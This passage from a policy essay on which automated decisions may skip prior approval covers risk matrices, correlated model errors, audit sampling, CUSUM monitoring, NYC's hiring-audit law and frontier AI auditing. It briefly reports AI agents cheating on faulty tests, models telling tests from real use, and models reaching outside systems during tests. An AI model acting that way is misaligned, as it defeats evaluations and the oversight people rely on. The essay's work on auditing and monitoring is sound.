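Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. This weakens any claim that a clean test result will hold in real use, particularly for agents, although the models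 tested are now old and recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

Even a stable cheating rate would not be enough to decide which actions to exempt from prior approval, because the harm from cheating depends on the task. If GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent held in real use, an agent that did 100,000 jobs a year would cheat in 800 of them. That might be tolerable for sorting files, but not for paying wages. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that harm could grow as a model becomes more capable, even if it cheats no more often.

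Researchers could adapt Vaid's method to test the effect of stakes directly. They could give an agent the same problem with the same faulty test, and say in half the runs that the code is for a hobby game and in the other half that it is for an insulin pump. A difference in cheating would show how far the agent's conduct depends on the apparent stakes. If the agent cheated in neither case, the result would still apply only to that kind of programming task, not to payments or patient questions.

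## What makes a decision low-risk: the seven cases compared

Regulators in the seven cases free decisions from prior approval on very different grounds.

| Case | What the line attaches to | Main criterion | Who classifies first | Evidence asked for | Has the line moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drones | The flight | Weight, height, distance from people, a pilot who can intervene | Operator | None for an open-category flight beyond registration, exams and class marks | Hardly; EASA revised the risk assessment in 2025 |
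| Automated cars | The system and its operating domain | Speed and type of road; since 2026, a safety case | Authority | Tests and audits | Widened from 60 to 130 km/h; narrowed for Cruise |
| US medical software | What the software does | Whether a professional can review the advice | Developer | None if exempt; a trial for IDx-DR | Widened in January 2026 |
| Utah renewals | One named system and its list of medicines | Renewal of a listed medicine | Company, with the state's agreement | Doctors' reviews, now 250 per group of medicines | Two medicines removed; new pilots added |
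| Government decisions | The system (Canada), the legal rule (Germany), the effect on a person (GDPR) | Impact score, lack of discretion, legal or similar effect | Department, legislature, data user | Questionnaire and sometimes peer review (Canada) | Canada changed its scoring |
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and role in a decision | Listed use, influence on the outcome | Provider | Written reasons and registration | High-risk class narrowed and postponed in 2026 |
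| General-purpose agents | The action or the deployment | Severity and reversibility | Company | Nothing binding | No binding line yet |

In every case except cars and the German rule, whoever first classifies the risk has an interest in the result. A good criterion is therefore one that an outsider can check afterwards.

### Six criteria that often disagree

Most of the cases use severity in some form. The drone rules approximate it with weight and height, the first car rules use speed, and Canada's questionnaire assigns points for effects on things like health and economic interests. After Robodebt, a regulator might measure financial losses as a share of the affected person's monthly income. The American exemption for medical software depends little on severity.

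Singapore's guidance for agents also relies on reversibility. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that robots, unlike purely virtual systems, can do immediate and irreversible physical harm. But software that moves nothing can also do lasting harm. The hypothetical housing agent only edited a list, and an applicant lost her flat as a result. A better measure of reversibility is how long people actually take to correct a mistake, which an agency can find by tracking a sample of known errors until someone corrects them.

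Severity and reversibility can rank decisions differently, since nobody can unsend a trivial email but an official can restore a wrongly withdrawn driving licence. Multiplying the harm per day by the number of days until correction makes such mistakes comparable. A courier who loses €100 a day without a licence loses €200 if an official corrects the mistake in two days and €6,000 if the correction takes sixty.

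Exposure is the easiest criterion to measure because it can be counted from a log of decisions, but regulators seldom limit it. The European Commission must consider how many people a use of AI could affect when adding it to the high-risk list. The contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic does not cap the number of renewals in the third phase, when doctors review only a sample.

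Germany's test is whether a decision involves discretion. Lawyers can usually tell from the statute, and an agency can check their reading by giving the same files to several officials separately. If the officials often disagree, the law probably leaves room for judgement. The FDA's test is whether a professional can check the result. Researchers can measure this by planting wrong advice and counting how often professionals catch it, as the mammogram experiment did. A pension calculation with 400 steps would pass the German test because it has one right answer, but it would fail the FDA's because no clerk has time to verify it.

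It also matters who bears the harm. The drone rules require distance from bystanders, who gain nothing from the flight. Dayos, which let an agent handle its own IT requests, bears most of the harm from a mistake itself. In the Robodebt scheme, welfare recipients were harmed by errors in a system that the government expected to save it money. A regulator could estimate what share of the expected loss falls on people who neither chose the system nor can avoid it. Considering this share may reverse a ranking by severity, because the case for waiving certification is stronger for an agent that risks €10,000 of its owner's money than for one that risks €100 of a pensioner's.

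### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

Since the criteria give different results, regulators combine them. Canada adds up points, while SORA uses a table to combine two classes, which makes it a kind of risk matrix. A typical matrix has probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other, and each cell has a level such as low or medium.

Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, an authority might count an error rate below 5 per cent as low, and a loss below €500 as low. It then rates a system low-risk if both are low and medium-risk if one is high.

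| | Error rate | Loss per error | Rating | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% (low) | €400 (low) | Low | €16.00 |
| System B | 6% (high) | €20 (low) | Medium | €1.20 |

System A needs no approval and System B does, although A's expected loss is 13 times as large. Moving the thresholds would fix this pair but misrank others. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains why. Combinations of probability and harm with the same expected loss lie on a falling curve, but the matrix's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve must cut through cells. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but can't remove them.

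Risk matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. In Cox's example, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the line between low and high at, say, 0.5, and probability equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, every risk rated medium has an expected harm of at most 0.125, and every risk rated low has at least that much. The matrix therefore ranks practically every pair of one medium and one low risk backwards, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly.

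Severity and frequency are often negatively correlated in practice, because safety work concentrates on making the worst accidents rare. To see how much this matters, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, examined twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from transfused blood. The correlation was strong, at −0.81. The matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones correctly, and the researchers had to add four invented data points to produce a reversal. The practical problem was poor resolution, since the "low" category held risks that differed a thousandfold. They recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them, which seems right for a certification boundary too.

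This is less of a problem for SORA's classes, because each step up in the ground risk class represents roughly ten times the risk, so adding or subtracting steps amounts to multiplying or dividing the risk. A point in Canada's system doesn't correspond to a fixed change in risk. In a simple points system, an extra point for reaching more people counts the same whether each of them stands to lose €1 or €10,000. Cox also warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Something like this happened when one Canadian department answered the same question about public scrutiny differently for two very similar models.

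### A million small decisions

Only one three-colour scheme for a 3 × 3 risk matrix meets Cox's consistency conditions, and it colours every harm in the mildest band green, however often it occurs. The green cells also can't be added up. According to the international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Yet the harm from a system that makes many decisions is mostly cumulative.

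How the errors are distributed also matters. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, or about 2,740 a day, and gets 1 in 365 of them wrong. The errors might be independent, or they might occur only when a shared fault, such as a bad update, makes every decision wrong for one day a year on average.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in an average year | 2,740 | 2,740 |
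| Errors on an ordinary day | 7 or 8 | 0 |
| Errors on a very bad day | 20 | 2,740 |
| Chance that 299 test cases on one day reveal nothing | 44% | 99.7% |
| Chance that 2,995 test cases on one day reveal nothing | 0.03% | 99.7% |

With independent errors, a day with more than 20 of them would come about once in 70 years. A larger test soon exposes independent errors but not the shared fault, because all the test cases come from the same day, so even 2,995 of them count as only one observation. A tester would have to take cases on about 1,090 different days, or three years, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. Testing when shared faults tend to begin is more practical, for instance straight after an update or when a supplier changes its data format.

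The same number of errors can also do more harm if they happen at once. Staff who can correct 100 decisions a day can keep up with 7 or 8 daily errors, but they need 27 days to clear 2,740. If the decisions are benefit payments, many of the people affected will miss their rent. A regulator can reduce the harm by limiting how many decisions a new version makes at first. If an update handles only a tenth of the cases on its first day, it can make at most 274 errors that day.

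One advantage of shared faults is that they are easier to notice and repair. Somebody will look into 2,740 complaints in a day, and one correction may resolve them all, whereas small independent errors can go unnoticed, as in the refund example. But a shared fault is noticeable only if people recognise the result as wrong and complain. Robodebt's income averaging was a shared fault that lasted four years.

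The same fault can also affect a person at several organisations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes earlier research as finding that when institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a formal argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A certifier who examines one organisation at a time would not see these combined effects.

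Buying different models is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old, but that trend gives little reason to expect more variety from newer ones.

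*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of this effect depends on the baseline chosen for independence and on the models and questions compared. Random choice is probably too low a baseline, because some questions are harder than others and one wrong answer may be more tempting than the rest. Whatever the reason, the errors still coincide, so a certifier who lets one model check another may miss the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

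They also simulated hiring with real CVs, letting each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been rightly rejected by every firm, since all the firms had the same job description and some applicants may not have been suitable for it.

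Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the danger is exaggerated. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and no knowledge of the algorithms, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out either way. They accept that this changes if every firm hires anyone above a fixed pass mark, because a second algorithm then gives a rejected candidate another chance. Decisions on benefits, prescriptions and study permits generally work this way, so the argument about a fixed number of jobs does not cover most of the decisions in the seven cases. Their other argument, that discrimination may be easier to find and remove if all the outcomes come from one algorithm, applies more widely.

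### Expected harm, worst case or rights

People who agree on all of these figures may still disagree about which decisions count as low-risk. One view is that the label should depend on expected harm, as in SORA's target of one death per million flight hours. This measure takes exposure into account and lets a regulator compare very different systems, but the result depends on how the regulator weighs one kind of harm against another. In the transfusion data, HIV has an expected harm of 0.1 and the much milder Epstein-Barr virus 90, because the researchers treated one HIV infection as equal to 1,000 Epstein-Barr infections. If they had treated it as equal to a million, HIV would have had the higher expected harm.

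Others would go by the worst case and call a decision low-risk only if no single mistake could be disastrous, which is close to Christiano's definition of low stakes. The EU takes this approach when it requires certification for drones that carry people. The approach protects against errors in the estimated probability, which is usually the least reliable number. Its weakness is that almost any decision could end badly through some chain of events, as the housing agent's polite email did. Regulators therefore have to exclude far-fetched cases, which still requires them to estimate probabilities.

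People who hold a rights-based view reject the calculation. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, can apply even to a small parking fine. Hedden and Raghavan report a related argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject the system, however well it works on average, if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the first screening is worth little to somebody who still does not get the job.

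Rights are a better basis for requiring explanations and appeals than for deciding which systems need certification. A certificate mainly shows that a system makes few enough errors, but it does not give anyone a hearing. A city could reasonably leave its parking-fine system uncertified and still owe every driver an answer from a person. The certification boundary should depend first on the worst case, because low average harm cannot make up for a mistake that kills someone. The remaining decisions can then be sorted by expected harm, including exposure.

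### Safe, convenient or unopposed

Safety explains the drone rules fairly well. The European Union (2019) reasoned in the preamble to its drone product rules that drones with the lowest-risk operations "should not be subject to classic aeronautical compliance procedures". Safety also explains the choice of diabetic eye tests well, because a specialist sees everyone the software refers. For cars, the choice between motorways and city streets had more to do with sales than with safety.

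In Utah, convenience played a large part. In its proposal, Doctronic said it would start with renewals because they burden the health system and fit what its assistant could already do. It chose medicines by demand, proposing to cover those most commonly prescribed in the state. It then narrowed the plan for safety, excluding controlled drugs and, as Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, all injectable medicines. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, the medical professionals who reviewed the plan before launch suggested many changes, and the final version included many of them. But the plan still covered blood thinners. A state choosing purely for safety would have left those out and started with vitamin D and allergy tablets.

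A developer can reasonably start with what is convenient, since it learns fastest where its product already works. This becomes a problem when the developer then cites "low-risk" as a reason for less scrutiny, as Doctronic did.

The company also chose a place where it could expect little resistance. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Utah had the "most mature AI sandbox" and a technology-friendly outlook, and Pavelle named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programmes. If companies can choose among regulators, they will tend to apply where the fewest decisions need prior approval. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) reports that the three pilots Utah added in October could eventually provide medicines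 and care plans without human review.

A lack of protest is poor evidence that a decision is low-risk, because the people with the most to lose are often the least organised. Utah's doctors could object through the medical board and European motorcyclists through their federation, but Australian welfare recipients had much less influence.

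## Checking a boundary over time

A well-drawn certification boundary can still fail in use. Somebody may put a system on the wrong side of it, the system may start making decisions outside its operating domain, or the domain itself may become riskier. An auditor has to check for each failure separately, because a system can pass one check and fail another.

| What the auditor checks | Records needed |
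|---|---|
| Is the system on the right side of the line? | Written reasons for the classification, instructions and advertising, evidence of how staff use the output |
| Does it stay inside its operating domain? | A log of every decision, with its inputs, time, software version and any escalation |
| Is the domain still low-risk? | Complaints, appeals, incidents, later outcomes, and how many people the decisions affect |

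Software can write the log automatically. Outcomes are harder to collect because they often appear later and elsewhere. For example, a patient might go to a hospital after an AI renews their prescription. When a regulator draws the boundary, it should therefore decide who must keep which records.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much can go wrong with classification alone. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software for hiring or promotion have needed a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias. They must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the law was the first to require such audits of commercial systems.

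The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes the figure.

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so two employers with the same program can reach different conclusions because they describe their hiring differently.

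In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

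The published audits are probably not typical either. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Not publishing may be rational for an employer, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad result could help rejected applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

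Publication was still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports by early November 2024, covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The responsible department waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

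Better call routing will help only a little, because applicants seldom know how much weight an employer gave the software. The department's promise to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools is more useful. The department also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division for data-driven investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). But the city's own use of AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that city agencies decide which AI tools to declare, and that some risk assessments are voluntary.

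A simple remedy would be to make employers declare any hiring software they consider exempt and give their reasons, much as EU providers must register exempted systems. An employer that used such software and published neither an audit nor a declaration would then clearly be breaking the law. Officials could check a random sample of declarations. If one in ten were wrong, a sample of 29 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong declaration.

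### How many files to review

Some limits of an operating domain are easy to check in full. A program can go through the log and flag every refund above €50 or every renewal of a medicine that is not on the list. But a person usually has to judge whether a decision was right, and people can review only a sample.

The sample-size formula also gives the chance that n randomly chosen files include at least one bad decision. It is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of decisions that are bad:

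| Share of decisions that are bad | 20 files | 40 files | 299 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% | 26% |

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 20 files has learned very little about a system that may be wrong 1 per cent of the time. Small samples are useful for finding common failures, though. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate that if a quarter of cases would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

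The chance of finding a bad decision depends on the number of files reviewed, and hardly at all on their share of the total. Utah's contract with Doctronic has doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month in its last phase. At 400 renewals a month, 5 per cent is 20 files, which gives an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one bad decision if 1 per cent are bad. At 6,000 a month, it is 300 files and a 95 per cent chance. A small programme can harm fewer people, so a weaker check is partly defensible. But if the company will later cite this record when asking for more freedom, the contract should set a minimum number of files as well as a percentage.

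These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 299 files falls from 95 to 78 per cent. An auditor can measure how many they miss by planting known errors, as in the mammogram experiment. The auditor should also draw the sample, since a company that picks its own files can leave out the embarrassing ones. For rare but grave errors, it makes sense to review extra files from the riskiest group, such as renewals of blood thinners, and report them separately so that they do not distort the overall error rate.

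### An alarm for a rising error rate

A system that passed last year's review may have become worse since. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal this by adding up small signs of trouble that would mean little in any single week.

Suppose the invented bank's staff re-examine 100 random refunds a week and normally find one error. Each week they add the number of errors to a running score and subtract 2. If the score falls below zero, they set it back to zero. If it reaches 3, they raise the alarm. Weeks with 1, 0, 3 and 1 errors give scores of 0, 0, 1 and 0. If the next three weeks bring 3, 2 and 4 errors, the score rises to 1, stays there and then reaches 3.

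The table shows how long the alarm takes on average if the score starts at zero, and how many wrong refunds the bank makes in the meantime at 23,000 refunds a week:

| True error rate | Average time to alarm | Wrong refunds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 159 weeks (a false alarm) | – |
| 2% | 9.4 weeks | about 4,300 |
| 3% | 3.4 weeks | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 1.6 weeks | about 1,800 |

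The bank makes more wrong refunds before the alarm if the error rate doubles than if it rises fivefold, because the smaller rise takes much longer to notice. Setting the alarm to go off at a score of 2 would cut the delay in detecting a doubling to 5.6 weeks, but false alarms would come about every 44 weeks instead of every three years. Which setting is better depends on what an investigation costs and how much harm a wrong decision does.

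A related method, the sequential probability-ratio test, compares two error rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. After each file, the auditor calculates how much better the results so far fit the unacceptable rate than the acceptable one, and stops once they clearly favour either. This suits a one-off decision, such as whether doctors may stop reviewing every prescription. Researchers have tried the test on old mortality data, including the deaths of patients of Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered many of them.

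*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes both methods for hospitals that use one AI model, the "judge", to grade the work of another. Clinicians would audit random cases, and the chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge. An alarm would not show whether the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients had changed. The paper also describes how a judge could miss a decline. An AI that writes medical notes might start leaving out follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stayed the same, and only the clinicians' review would reveal the omissions.

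### When to reconsider the risk

Error rates alone can't show whether a domain is still low-risk. If a pharmacy chain extends an AI renewal service from healthy adults to care-home residents, the same share of wrong decisions could do far more harm. Several events should therefore prompt a new assessment:

- **A changed model.** Updates that a change control plan already covers are the exception.
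- **New users.** There may be many more of them, or they may be more easily harmed.
- **New uses.** Scope creep rarely comes with an announcement, so an auditor should search the log for unfamiliar kinds of request.
- **Incidents.** These include serious harm, the return of a fault that the developer had supposedly fixed, and an alarm on the chart.
- **A fixed expiry date.** This catches slow changes that no single event marks.

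*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every audit finding about companies that build the most capable AI models state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as company governance at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day.

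This is better than relying on a date alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York accepts a bias audit for a year. A vendor could replace its model several times in that period. But somebody has to define which changes matter. If every small update ended a permission, developers would delay fixing faults, and the regulator would soon approve updates without reviewing them.

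An expiry date is useful only if the permission ends automatically when nobody renews it. The regulator also needs enough staff to examine each renewal. If 500 permissions expire in the same week, the regulator will probably renew most of them without examining them properly, so it should spread the dates over the year.

### Narrowing quickly, widening slowly

Instead of imposing a ban, a regulator that finds a problem can lower the ceiling on each decision, exclude a group of users, order a return to the previous software version, or bring back human supervision, as California did with Cruise. Bodkin and colleagues suggest similar graduated responses for AI laboratories. One failed audit would pause the affected work until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to roll back earlier releases.

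Before switching a system off, the regulator should find out what will replace it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* warns that disabling an AI judge may remove a safeguard if the judge blocks unsafe outputs or directs urgent cases to the right place. Similarly, suspending an autonomous eye test could leave many people with diabetes unexamined, which may be worse than a somewhat higher error rate.

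Widening a permission should take more evidence than narrowing it, mainly because widening one wrongly does more harm. If the bank's regulator narrows a permission needlessly, some customers wait for a member of staff, but if it widens one wrongly, the system makes bad decisions until somebody notices. A clean record in one domain is also weak evidence about the next. In the example, 9 errors in 300 files over three weeks were enough to raise the alarm, but adding a new type of dispute would take 299 files of that type without an error.

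Repeated applications also call for caution, because a poor system can pass by luck if it tries often enough. Suppose a system is wrong on 2 per cent of files, and the regulator will widen its permission after any month in which 100 reviewed files contain no error. The system has a 13 per cent chance of passing in a given month, but an 82 per cent chance of passing at least once in a year. The regulator should therefore count every attempt.

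A regulator that acts on weak evidence will sometimes restrict a good system, so it should treat the first restriction as temporary and investigate quickly. If the alarm was false, it should restore the old permission without demanding the evidence it would want for a wider permission. Companies may also hide incidents to avoid restrictions. Because the regulator depends on their reports, penalties should be much harsher for concealing an incident than for having one.

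### Who audits, who pays and what they may see

Management research is fairly consistent on how to keep certificates accurate. According to Cihon and colleagues, qualified independent assessors should check a system continuously and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The checks should not be so onerous that they deter good applicants, but failing one should be expensive.

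New York's arrangement falls short of this. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and most employers lease their software from a vendor. Typically neither the employer nor the auditor can see the training data or the inner workings of the model. The city's rules also don't specify how an auditor should get access, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, so two honest auditors could examine quite different things.

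An auditor whose client can go elsewhere next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the client never asks. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution which found that both third-party auditors and the companies they inspected reported false data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The most direct would be for a regulator to charge every company a fee and assign the auditors itself, though the regulator must then know enough to tell good auditors from bad ones.

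Somebody should check the auditors as well. Brundage and co-authors want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. But the New York figures support the case for checking auditors, since a second review of the same 32 reports found 17 potential problems where the first had found one.

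Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first of their four assurance levels, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for the most capable AI in general, and the second soon for the leading companies. An audit certificate that leaves out the level of access is therefore hard to interpret, because "no problems found" may mean that the auditor lacked the access to find any.

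Even full access to documents and computer systems may not be enough. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and that a person can approve code without understanding it. In their proposed "comprehension audit", an independent auditor picks an important piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They must know the code's design and behaviour thoroughly, but need not explain what goes on inside a neural network, which nobody in the industry fully understands. The same test would be useful on a smaller scale. For example, a bank's staff should be able to explain why their system treats a dispute as a double charge. If they cannot, they are unlikely to notice when it starts to get this wrong.

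### The auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire

The largest AI companies will soon try some of these ideas. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

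The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that they agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal teams, hiring the auditors and announcing how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

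The auditor assesses a company's controls, but this is not certification, because the accord does not require outside approval before a model is released. An auditor hired in December may also have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. Those standards will be internal, so a company with undemanding ones could pass easily.

The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers problems that a check on finished products would miss. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached outside systems during tests. An auditor who saw only the released product could not have investigated those incidents. How much the new auditors find will depend on their contracts, so each company should publish who its auditor is, who can dismiss them, and which records and staff they may consult.
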